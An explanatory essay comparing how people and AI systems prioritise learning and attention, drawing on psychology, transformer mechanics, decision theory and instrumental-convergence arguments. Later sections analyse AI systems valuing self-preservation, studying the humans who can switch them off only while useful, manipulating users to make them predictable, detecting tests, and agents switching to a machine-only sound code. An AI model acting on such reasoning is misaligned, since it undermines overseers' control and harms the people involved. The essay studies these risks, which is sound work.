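# Would Advanced AI Systems Attend to and Learn the Same Things as Humans?

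## What learning priorities and attention are, in people and in AI systems

Learning priorities are the things a learner learns first, learns best or makes an effort to find out. Both people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have them. Most AI systems are now neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Attention is narrower and means selecting some of the available information for further processing. Whether highly capable AI systems would share human priorities and attend to the same things as people is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

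The question combines three that people often confuse: which features of its input a system uses to produce an answer, what it learns first and best, and what it seeks out when it has a choice. A birdwatcher, for example, may identify birds mainly by song although she also knows their plumage. She may have learned the garden birds years before the waders, and in winter she may drive to an estuary hoping to see a rare gull. A stranger who knew one of these facts could not infer the others. Likewise, a language model may have learned a great deal of botany from its training text but look up plants only when a user's request calls for it.

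Definitions of attention and learning in AI research tend to cover ability but not priorities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, defines attention as the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular stimuli, thoughts or task demands, and learning as the ability to acquire knowledge, skills or understanding. It treats a system's propensities, meaning what the system tends to do, separately from its abilities. Learning priorities are propensities, because two systems could score the same on every test of learning and still learn different things when left to themselves.

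### What directs people

Psychologists define attention in many ways, but *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) identifies the flexible control of limited computational resources as the common core. In vision, for example, only the fovea, a small part of the retina, sees fine detail, so each of the several eye movements a person makes every second selects one place to see clearly. Salient features such as edges, colour contrast, brightness and motion draw the gaze quickly and without effort, and viewers of the same picture tend to look first at the same places. Goals also guide the gaze, so viewers' eye movements change if an experimenter asks them to judge the age of a person in a picture, although a salient distractor can still capture their gaze against their intention.

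What people attend to affects what they learn. In an experiment that Lindsay describes, people watched a stream of red and green shapes, looking for immediate repeats in one colour. Unknown to them, certain shapes tended to appear together in triplets. Afterwards they found the real triplets more familiar than random ones, but only in the colour they had attended to. People can sometimes learn without attending, however. In another experiment, they looked for target letters while dots too faint to notice drifted in the background. They later became better at judging the one direction of drift that had accompanied the targets.

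Some of this direction seems to be there from the start. Newborns look longer at face-like patterns than at the same patterns upside down. They also attend readily to speech, and *Mouth Movements as Possible Cues of Social Interest at Birth* points out that a fetus hears voices well before it can see a face. *Speech Intonation Induces Enhanced Face Perception in Infants* also includes direct gaze and the high, slow speech that adults use with babies among the early preferences.

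Researchers dispute how far this is an interest in faces as such. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* leaves open the possibility that newborns only like some simpler visual feature that faces happen to have. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, the preference for faces in still images appears at birth, is missing from most studies of infants between one and three months old, and returns reliably after about three and a half months. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that five-month-olds who watched a woman brushing her hair remembered the brushing but not the woman. They remembered her only when the researchers doubled the viewing time or removed the repetitive action.

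Experience then narrows what infants can tell apart. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite findings that six-month-olds can tell one human face from another and one monkey face from another, but have specialised in human faces by nine months. Between six and twelve months, infants also get better at hearing the sounds of their native language and worse at hearing foreign ones. A crude initial bias may therefore be enough to make a child a specialist in people, if the child is surrounded by people who move and talk.

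Curiosity directs what people go looking for, and psychologists have two main accounts of it. In the information-gap account, which George Loewenstein proposed in 1994, curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what she knows about a topic and what she wants to know, and it feels like deprivation. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* cites as support a brain-imaging study in which blurry pictures activated regions associated with conflict and arousal, while relieving the curiosity activated regions associated with reward. But many researchers reject the idea that curiosity is unpleasant. In the learning-progress account, curiosity tracks how quickly a person's predictions are improving. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* notes that this idea has roots in robotics, where engineers used it to build machines that explore by themselves.

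The accounts part company over hopeless tasks. On a problem that nobody can solve the gap in knowledge stays as wide as ever, whereas progress is nil. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people 250 turns to spend as they liked on four guessing games. In each game the player guessed which food a cartoon monster preferred and then saw the answer. Three games followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth the preferences were random, so there was nothing to learn. Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of game *i* at turn *t* as

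U(i,t) = w_PC × PC(i,t) + w_LP × LP(i,t)

Here PC is the player's success rate over the last 15 turns at that game, LP (learning progress) is the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns, and the two coefficients w differ from player to player. The model with both terms fit more than 70% of players better than the models with only one. Among players whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who simply sought out games they did badly at. Players who were told to learn and expected a test learned more on average, but they also spent 37% of their turns on the random game. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game were similarly drawn to learning progress, and also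 to novelty.

A result from November 2026 fits poorly with the view of curiosity as deprivation. Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir measured how long 5,831 people would wait for the answers to trivia and household-tip questions, and found that a satisfying answer made people more curious about related questions (Zuckerman Institute, *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less*, 2026). If curiosity were only a discomfort, an answer should reduce it. Defenders of the information-gap theory can reply that a good answer reveals further gaps, which this finding alone does not rule out.

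Philosophers also distinguish between what an agent wants terminally, for its own sake, and what it wants instrumentally, because it helps to get something else. Human curiosity can be either. A driver checks the traffic report to choose a route, but people also seek information they cannot use. In studies reviewed by Ten and colleagues, participants asked for information about future events even though they could do nothing about them. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, hold that organisms model the world to act in it, but they also list the intrinsic value of understanding among human goals. The two claims are compatible if evolution favoured curiosity because it was useful, while curious people value knowledge for its own sake.

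Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, puts the considerations into one formula. Leaving out the expectation signs, the value of pursuing a question is

V = ψI − λC + τL − φO

where I is the value of settling this question on its own, C is the cost of asking, L is the return from the further questions that the answer opens up, and O is the value of leaving the matter open for now. The Greek letters stand for how much the agent cares about each term, and they can drift: a long run of quick, cheap answers may make slow inquiry less attractive. I and L do not correspond to terminal and instrumental value, since I can include a practical payoff. The formula does make it easy to see what an instrumental interest lacks. Once an answer has no further use, nothing is left to set against the cost of asking. An agent with a terminal interest may still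 ask.

### What directs an AI system

In an AI system the source of direction changes from one stage of its life to the next. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, most of it written by people. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss, a measure of its error, is −log p, where p is the probability that it gave to the token that in fact came next. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower the average loss. In the general form that Dupoux and colleagues give,

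θ* = arg min E[ L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar) ]

which means: find the weights θ for which the network's output f_θ, given an input from the data, comes closest on average to the target. Nothing in the formula represents how much a fact matters to anyone. A wrong digit in a drug dose costs the model no more than an equally improbable comma. Human concerns enter through the data, in what people chose to write about and how often. The model also does not look for anything at this stage. Methods of this kind, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, have no built-in mechanism for deciding which data to acquire next, and engineers make that choice.

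Reinforcement learning comes next for most current systems. Here the system acts, and training strengthens the actions that lead to reward. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

the expected total of the rewards r for taking action a in situation s at each time t, where π is the system's way of choosing actions and γ, a number below one, discounts later rewards. The system's own behaviour now affects what it gets to see, so it can in a real sense explore. But it receives a signal only about what changes the reward. A coding model whose reward depends on passing tests has every incentive to learn what makes tests pass, and none, from that source, to learn what makes code pleasant to read. Designers can also pay a system for exploring as such, with an intrinsic reward.

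After deployment, learning in the sense of changing weights more or less stops. Dupoux and colleagues, referring to weights, say that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", whereas a toddler who meets a new toy may experiment with it, copy a playmate, follow a parent's instructions or just daydream about it. A deployed agent, meaning a model that uses software tools over many steps, still chooses what to read and write down. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use models from the AI company Anthropic, builds an agent that compares eight organisms used in ageing research. The documents come to about 329,000 tokens, and models recall information less accurately as the text in front of them grows. The surrounding software can summarise or clear old material once the text passes a set length, but the model decides when to save a note in a memory folder. If it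 records that killifish live only four to six months, it can use that fact in its next session instead of having to find it again.

Models differ in what they save. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes that two of the company's models kept while playing a Pokémon video game. After 14,000 steps, the older model, Sonnet 3.5, had 31 files and was still in the second town. Many of the files transcribed what minor characters said, and two were near-duplicates about caterpillars. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three badges and had ten files in orderly folders, including one of lessons from its own failures. The comparison is more an illustration than an experiment, since the newer model is better at most things and its notes may be as much a result of that as a cause. Still, the two models saved different information from the same kind of game, and neither model's weights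 changed during play.

### Why the attention mechanism is not attention

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The transformer's central component is misleadingly called "attention". It computes how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part.

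Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, explains it with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The network holds a representation of each word, a list of numbers that encodes it. From each representation it computes three more lists: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of each word, which yields a score for each. It scales the scores and converts them into positive shares that add up to one. The new representation of "bank" draws on every word's value in proportion to its share. In symbols,

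Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the conversion into shares. Suppose, to invent some numbers and ignore the other words, that the scaled scores for "river", "crossing" and "the" are 3, 1 and 0. The shares are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and "bank" takes on the sense of a riverside. (A model that writes from left to right blocks the use of later words, so there "river" could draw on "bank" but "bank" could not draw on "river".)

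Unlike a spotlight, this procedure covers every word at once. While "bank" draws on "river", every other word draws on its own neighbours, and no word goes unprocessed for lack of capacity. The original design ran the calculation eight times in parallel in each of six layers, so every word had 48 separate sets of shares in the part of the network that reads the input. The shares in each set must add up to one, which creates a competition of sorts. But Lindsay judges that the mechanism serves to produce a good encoding and lacks an obvious top-down component, the kind of control by current goals that changes a viewer's eye movements. She suggests that the closest parallel in psychology is priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital".

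Other papers argue that transformer attention differs from human attention because it lacks a separate controller. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that in brains a separate system can withhold or release an item held in memory, whereas a transformer ranks and retrieves in a single operation. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) makes a similar point about top-down attention, though it allows that salience-driven attention might count as a variant of what transformers do. Transformer attention does resemble human memory retrieval, and "retrieval" might have been a better name for it. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) likens the mechanism to the way readers use cues to retrieve earlier words, and uses transformers to predict human reading times, but cautions that they were not designed to model human language processing.

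A large share for a word is therefore poor evidence about a system's priorities, and Lindsay warns that the shares may not even explain the output. AI systems can still show attention in the general sense. An agent that opens two files out of fifty has selected some of the available information, and a different instruction might have led it to open two others. Researchers can find out what directs that selection only by watching what the agent does.

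### Why alignment theorists ask

The question matters partly because people want to understand what an AI system is thinking, which is easier if its concepts resemble theirs. Lange and Kording describe a broken vase in two ways. In one, kinetic energy becomes localised stress that exceeds the material's toughness, and cracks spread through countless molecules. In the other, the cat knocked it off the shelf. People favour the second partly because their attention and working memory are limited. A system with far more of both might rely less on concepts like "cat" and "shelf", and a researcher who looked inside it might not recognise the concepts she found. Lange and Kording expect machines to be easier to interpret if they have human-like inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Some alignment theorists think the structure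 of the world would push very different learners towards the same concepts.

Another reason is that an AI system cannot act on what people value unless it learns what that is. Much of it is hard to state and appears in data only indirectly, in what people praise, regret or put up with. A system that learns these values late or badly could be very capable and still get them wrong. Learning them well would not guarantee that the system acts on them, because understanding human values is useful for dealing with people even to someone who does not share them.

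Pretraining on human text gives current models a thorough grounding in human affairs, whatever their goals, but an advanced system that chose its own questions might lose interest in people. If its interest were instrumental, a means to other goals, it would last as long as people could help or hinder the system, and it might not extend much beyond what they notice and what persuades them. A terminal interest, one held for its own sake, would last longer, but it would not necessarily include goodwill. A system could be interested in people and still harm them, as collectors kill the butterflies they study.

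## How an agent's goals decide what is worth learning

Decision theory offers a way to calculate how strong an agent's instrumental interest in a fact should be. The value of information is the expected value of the best action the agent could choose after learning the fact, minus the expected value of the best action it could choose without it. For an unknown X,

VoI(X) = E_x[ max_a E(U | a, x) ] − max_a E(U | a)

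where a ranges over the available actions, x over the possible answers, and U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. In the first term the agent hears the answer and then picks the best action for it. In the second it has to pick one action to cover every answer.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set this out in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Howard objected that Claude Shannon's information theory deals only with probabilities. By Shannon's measure, news that you have lost everything on the stock market and news that there is whale steak for supper are equally informative if they were equally improbable. A language model's pretraining loss, −log p, is the same measure.

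Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. It considers all costs from 0 to 1 equally likely, and all lowest rival bids from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. If it could learn its own cost first, it would adjust its bid a little and expect 28/96, so learning the cost is worth only 1/96. Learning the rival's bid is worth 27/96, because the company could then bid just below it, or stay out if the price was too low. Both unknowns affect the profit, but only the rival's bid makes much difference to what the company should do. Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, so what an agent already knows affects what else it has reason to learn.

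### One fact, three agents

Suppose three couriers each believe there is a one-half probability that a mountain pass is open. Each can take the long road, which is worth 60 to any of them, or try the pass. They differ only in what they want. The urgent courier sees no value in a late delivery, so trying the pass is worth 100 to it if the pass is open and 0 if it is closed. The patient courier minds delay less, so its values are 100 if the pass is open and 50 if it is closed. The careful courier cares most about delivering its goods unbroken, and the mountain road is rough, so its values are 50 if the pass is open and 0 if it is closed.

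| Courier | B if open | B if closed | Best choice without the fact | Average with the fact | Value of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 100 | 0 | A, worth 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Patient | 100 | 50 | B, worth 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Careful | 50 | 0 | A, worth 60 | 60 | 0 |

Without knowing whether the pass is open, the urgent courier takes the long road, since the pass is worth only 50 on average. If it knows, it gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half. The patient courier would have tried the pass anyway, so knowing saves it only 10 points on the days when the pass is closed. The careful courier takes the long road whatever it hears, so knowing is worth nothing to it, even though the state of the pass changes the worth of B by 50 points, as much as it does for the patient courier.

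Information tends to be worth most when a decision is close. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a 1982 proof that if an uncertain option becomes better or worse by the same amount in every case, perfect information about it is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent. For example, if both of the urgent courier's payoffs from the pass rose by 10, A and B would be level at 60 and the fact would be worth 25. Agents with different goals find different decisions close, so different facts are worth learning for them, even if they live in the same world and agree about everything in it.

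### When free evidence can hurt

The careful courier has no reason to ask about the pass, but it has no reason to avoid hearing about it either. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that free evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had done so in an unpublished note.

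Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof by analogy. A government that wants to maximise total income can impose one tax regime on the whole of the United States, or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state does at least as well in every state, and so at least as well overall. An agent that looks before it acts can likewise pick the best action for each answer, and nothing prevents it from picking the action it would have taken anyway. If f(a, x) is what answer x contributes to the expected utility of action a, then

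Σ_x max_a f(a, x) ≥ max_a Σ_x f(a, x)

Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the expected gain is strictly positive whenever the evidence has some chance of changing the decision. This gain is an average over what the evidence might show, so misleading evidence can still leave an agent worse off in a particular case.

The proof assumes that looking uses up no money, time or opportunity and doesn't change the stakes. Skyrms illustrates a violation of the second condition with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he checked it by lighting it. In a less drastic case from Pruss (2026), starting a car to test it burns some of the fuel that a bet about the car depends on.

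The agent must also maximise expected utility, update by conditionalization (its new probability for each hypothesis is its old probability given the evidence), and be sure that it will keep doing both. A prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees would do better to keep his eyes shut. The agent's decision theory matters too. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains a million dollars only if a good predictor expected the player to take that box and leave a visible thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act partly by what it is evidence for, leave the thousand. Skyrms points out that they should also refuse a free look into the opaque box, because after looking they would take the thousand as well, which is a sign that the million is missing.

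Ahmed and Salow have a stranger counterexample, a clock with sixty unmarked positions and a single hand. With a glance, you can locate the hand to within one position either way. If it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and since two of those are even, you think an even number is more likely. If it points to an even number, you think an odd one is more likely. Suppose you are offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. You would buy neither before looking, but after looking you would buy the one that loses. The example requires that you cannot tell precisely what your own evidence is, which some epistemologists deny. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Wheeler defends the theorem by arguing that learning has a hidden downside in the supposed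 exceptions, which the agent should simply weigh. This seems right about the match and the car, but it is harder to see what the hidden downside would be with the clock.

For the comparison between people and AI systems, these exceptions matter less than a limit of the theorem itself. The theorem shows that the value of information is never negative, but that value can be zero, and getting information almost always takes some time or effort. So ideal agents need not all want to know everything, and they may come to know different things. If asking about the pass would lose a courier even one point, the careful courier should not ask, though the other two still should.

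### Reading incentives off a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for whether an agent could have any reason to observe a variable. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points represent the agent's decision and its utility. It requires no probabilities or payoffs. An earlier version, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), uses the term "observation incentive" for cases where a variable has positive value of information.

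Their example is a system that predicts the grades of university applicants. The system's utility is its accuracy, and its inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. In this imaginary population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these.

We can test whether a variable is worth observing by drawing an arrow from it to the decision, as if the agent could observe it, and treating the decision and all the agent's other observations as known. We then check whether any path is open between the variable and the utility that the decision can influence, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known fact closes a path if it lies in the middle of a causal chain or is a common cause of the points on either side. Where two arrows meet at a common effect, the path is closed unless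 the agent knows that effect or something downstream of it. If every path is closed, observing the variable is worthless, whatever the probabilities and utilities in the model.

High school passes the test because a causal path runs from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender fails, and so does race. Race influences grades, but only through the high school, which the system already observes. If the university hid the high school from the system, race would become worth observing. An agent may therefore ignore an important cause because it has a better source of information further down the causal chain.

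A positive result is much less informative than a negative one, because it guarantees only that the variable would have value under some set of numbers. All three couriers have the same diagram, in which the state of the pass and the choice of road both lead to the payoff. This diagram allows the fact to be valuable in every case, although the actual values are 20, 5 and 0. The method can rule out an interest, but, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot compare the strengths of incentives, and it requires someone to know the causal structure. It also applies only to a single decision and to variables which that decision does not influence.

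### What almost any goal gives reason to learn

Everything so far suggests that agents with different goals would learn different things, but the argument from instrumental convergence suggests they would learn many of the same things. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain instrumental values would improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources, and expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons.

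The value-of-information formula helps to show why general causal knowledge should rank high for agents with very different goals. Knowing how heat moves, what makes steel crack or how electricity reaches a building is relevant to far more decisions than knowing whether a particular mountain pass is open today. Those decisions arise in pursuing almost any goal, and even a small benefit in each would add up.

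Knowledge of its own abilities should be useful to an agent whatever its goals, since an agent that overrates itself will choose plans it cannot carry out. Systems that can rewrite their own software have a further reason to learn about themselves. Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* that such a change affects the system's entire future. A faster learning algorithm would benefit the system forever, but a mistake that altered its goals would be a lasting disaster by its present goals. Even a robot built to play chess would therefore try to understand itself in detail before it changed anything. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because people have no drive to file tax returns, even though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for them.

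An agent's situation matters for the same reason as its abilities. Recent models often remark during evaluations that they may be under test. This is evidence that they attend to their own situation, but it does not show that they do so to serve a goal. Text about testing AI systems is common, and a model may recognise a test as it would any familiar kind of text, without having a goal that the information serves. Better evidence of such a goal would be a model that looked for signs of a test only when the answer should change its behaviour.

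The last broad subject worth learning about is other agents. They can supply what a system lacks or stop it from acting, and Omohundro notes that adversaries have an incentive to find and exploit a system's irrationalities. An agent that others could defeat therefore has reason to learn who they are and what they have noticed.

One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a fact before its use is known. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, answers that a system could learn from experience how often apparently useless information turns out to be useful. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but a discoloured patch of ground only when digging takes little effort. It could do this without human-like curiosity. On this account, most agents would investigate things that are merely odd as well as those that are plainly useful, though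 what counts as odd depends on what the agent expected.

### How far the argument reaches

Bostrom notes that an agent may not always seek more knowledge. It may need little knowledge of its own if it has reliable expert advice, and it might prefer to have less if knowledge takes a lot of resources to get or keep. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims about until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also have strategic reasons to stay ignorant, since others may be able to see what it knows and treat it accordingly.

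The argument also doesn't establish how much an agent would want to learn. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same objection about power, noting that most people pursue some money but very few find world domination appealing. Similarly, two agents may both have reason to learn physics, but one may learn only as much as a plumber needs.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three strengths of convergence using an agent with randomly generated preferences that chooses between two courses of action. A ranking of the courses is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is almost certain to. Weak convergence would hold even if agents were evenly divided. Good's theorem, on its own, supports only something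 like weak convergence for knowledge, because it allows the value of a fact to be zero. A stronger claim requires showing that a particular kind of knowledge would change many agents' decisions enough to justify the effort of learning it.

Some critics think divergence is just as natural as convergence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reports their argument that agents with different goals may pursue different intermediate strategies, and treats convergence as holding only under some conditions.

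When applied to learning, the two claims are compatible because they concern different levels of detail. Suppose one AI system runs a tuna fleet for profit and another restores coral reefs. Both have reason to learn about ocean chemistry, storms, the limits of their equipment and the officials who issue permits. But only the first needs to know the price of tuna in each port, and only the second needs to know the temperature at which coral larvae settle. Neither has much use for the other's specialist knowledge, just as the careful courier has little use for knowing the state of the pass. Bostrom similarly holds that an agent's instrumental values are predictable but its specific actions are not. The argument predicts that agents with different goals will learn about the same broad subjects but not the same details.

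This argument also assumes an agent with fairly stable goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to involve a unitary optimizer with one overriding goal that determines all the rest, whereas language models adapt to context and can give answers that seem to express inconsistent values. What is worth learning for such a model may depend more on the prompt than on anything lasting in the model. This objection is stronger against predictions about present chatbots than against predictions about a future system that pursues one project for years.

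### Whether an AI would keep studying humans

An AI system with almost any goal has reason to study people, because people currently own the computers it runs on, grant its permissions and can switch it off. Bostrom remarks that humans might be a threat to a superintelligence and are certainly a physical resource.

The couriers' numbers can show how this reason fades as people lose influence. Suppose an AI system doesn't know whether people will oppose its preferred plan, and the probability that they will is one half. The plan yields 100 points if they don't and a lower amount, x, if they do, while a safe alternative yields 60 either way. If opposition would ruin the plan, x is 0 and knowing what people will do is worth 20 points. That value stays at 20 until x reaches 20. Above that, the system would try the plan even without knowing, and the value of knowing is 30 − x/2, which falls to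 5 at x = 50 and to 0 at x = 60. At x = 60, opposition would still reduce the plan's yield by 40 points, but predicting it is no longer worth any effort for this decision, because the system would go ahead regardless. An AI system could therefore lose its instrumental interest in people well before they lost their influence over its results.

The system's interest in human psychology might also be shallow while it lasted. If people's motives affect an outcome only through their decisions, a system that can observe those decisions doesn't need to know the motives to predict the outcome. Motives are still useful for predicting decisions people haven't made yet, which is probably the usual case for a system that plans ahead. But even then, the system needs to understand psychology only well enough to make the prediction.

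An AI system could also reduce how much it needs to learn about people by changing them. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Such a system benefits from learning about its users, but emotional users may be easier to predict, so it may do better by promoting posts that stir up strong emotions.

An AI system might stay interested in humans for longer for several reasons. Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion applies most clearly to a singleton, an agent without serious rivals. A system that faced rivals might need human allies and therefore have to understand them. A system that suspected it was living in a simulation would have reason to study whoever might be running the simulation, and humans could be its best evidence about them. Bostrom also imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and which, having made them,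 keeps checking the count because it has no better use for its resources. A system with spare resources might also keep studying people, for the small chance that they would matter to its goals again.

Such study would require few living people, or none. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* holds that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy even real curiosity about them. An instrumental interest would be even easier to satisfy, since the records people have already left might be enough.

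## How limits on time, computation and communication shape attention

Whether a fact is worth learning depends partly on how much time and computation it takes to learn, which differs between people and machines. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thinking to three limits: people have short lives, one small brain each, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, points out that all vertebrates share these limits but machines need not. An AI system without them might therefore lack some habits that people regard as part of intelligence.

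### Three human limits

People have limited time, so they have to learn from limited data. Nobody gets a million hours of experience, and some things, such as how to recognise a tiger, must be learned from few examples because learning slowly can be fatal. People manage this by starting with strong inductive biases, some of which evolved, as did a gazelle's ability to run soon after birth. Limited time also makes a fact more valuable the earlier one learns it, because there are more chances to use it, so people have reason to explore when they are young and to rely on what they know when they are old.

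AI developers can often get more data instead of trying to build in good biases, and this has usually worked better. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens. Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk nonstop for over 5,000 years to say as much. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, at least a thousand times less than a large language model. But it also cites a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a child has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes by the age of four, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. Children are therefore short of data only if most of this visual input is not processed beyond the eyes.

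Machines can be short of data too. Griffiths gives the examples of particle physics, cosmology, and software that must adapt to new users before they stop using it. He expects machine learning in such settings to look more like human learning.

The brain's capacity does not increase when a problem gets harder, so people break hard problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need about 50 moves. They work in stages, such as completing one side, and use memorised sequences that would fit in a short booklet. A computer can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer by consulting a very large table, but its solutions have little structure that a person could learn from. Go experts have likewise found some computer play alien because they could not tell what the moves were for. In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) see the brain's limits as a reason why people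 look for simple rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs of different sizes, each extra disc multiplies the possible positions without changing the rules, so a learner that cannot store the positions has to find the rules.

Current language models fit this contrast only partly, because they often reason in written steps, as people do. They may have learned this from human text, but it also helps them by allowing more calculation than the fixed amount available in a single pass through the network.

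People need teachers, writing and scientific journals because they communicate slowly. A person's experience is lost when she dies unless she has passed some of it on, so human groups accumulate knowledge as culture and let their members specialise. By contrast, Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for an AI system that can first transfer its data to another copy.

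Culture also leaves things out, since people pass on only what others have time to take in. Xie and Alanwar write that a scientific paper turns a branching search into a single story and drops the failed experiments. Some researchers have tried replacing the paper with a package for AI agents that keeps the failures and the raw evidence. In tests Xie and Alanwar cite, this raised accuracy on questions about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%, and success at reproducing it from 57.4% to 64.4%.

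Developers can copy a model's weights, so every copy has what the original learned in training. Models from different developers can't share knowledge so easily and still need some common code. Xie and Alanwar argue that people need a shared language because their minds are separate, but that language carries information slowly because people think slowly. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Machines could share a language that carries information faster. In a hackathon demonstration in early 2025, two voice agents began a conversation in English and switched to a modem-like sound code after each confirmed that the other was an AI.

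### How much information people take in

The most discussed estimate of human capacity, about 10 bits per second, comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

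People seem to process information slowly even when their fingers aren't holding them back. In one record-breaking blindfolded solution of a Rubik's cube, the competitor inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before he put the blindfold on. In that time he had to identify one of about 2^65 possible arrangements, which is 65 bits of information, or 11.8 bits per second. The rate for the record in memorising binary digits is 4.9 bits per second, for professional play at the video game StarCraft it is 10, and for reading it is 28 to 45. The light-sensitive cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister conclude that only about one bit in 100 million affects behaviour. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

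Critics mainly object to what the figure leaves out. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. It includes the choice of which face of the cube to turn, but not the grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch needed to turn it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar report that Sauerbrei and his colleague Pruszynski later made the same objection in a published comment.

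The number also depends on the method. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second for listening to English by counting letters, while the figure of 39 bits per second for speech comes from a study that measured information per syllable. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control at only 3 to 4 bits per second. Even the highest of these estimates is tiny compared with what the eye takes in, so the dispute matters little for deliberate attention.

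This objection matters more for learning, because people might absorb a great deal without noticing. In reply, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment on kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to edges that covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, which amounts to learning only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)). They argue that other statistics of natural scenes would add only a few bits each. This part of their case is less secure, since it generalises from a few simple properties of images to everything that people might learn unconsciously. They accept that unconscious learning could in principle exceed the limit, but say nobody has convincingly explained how.

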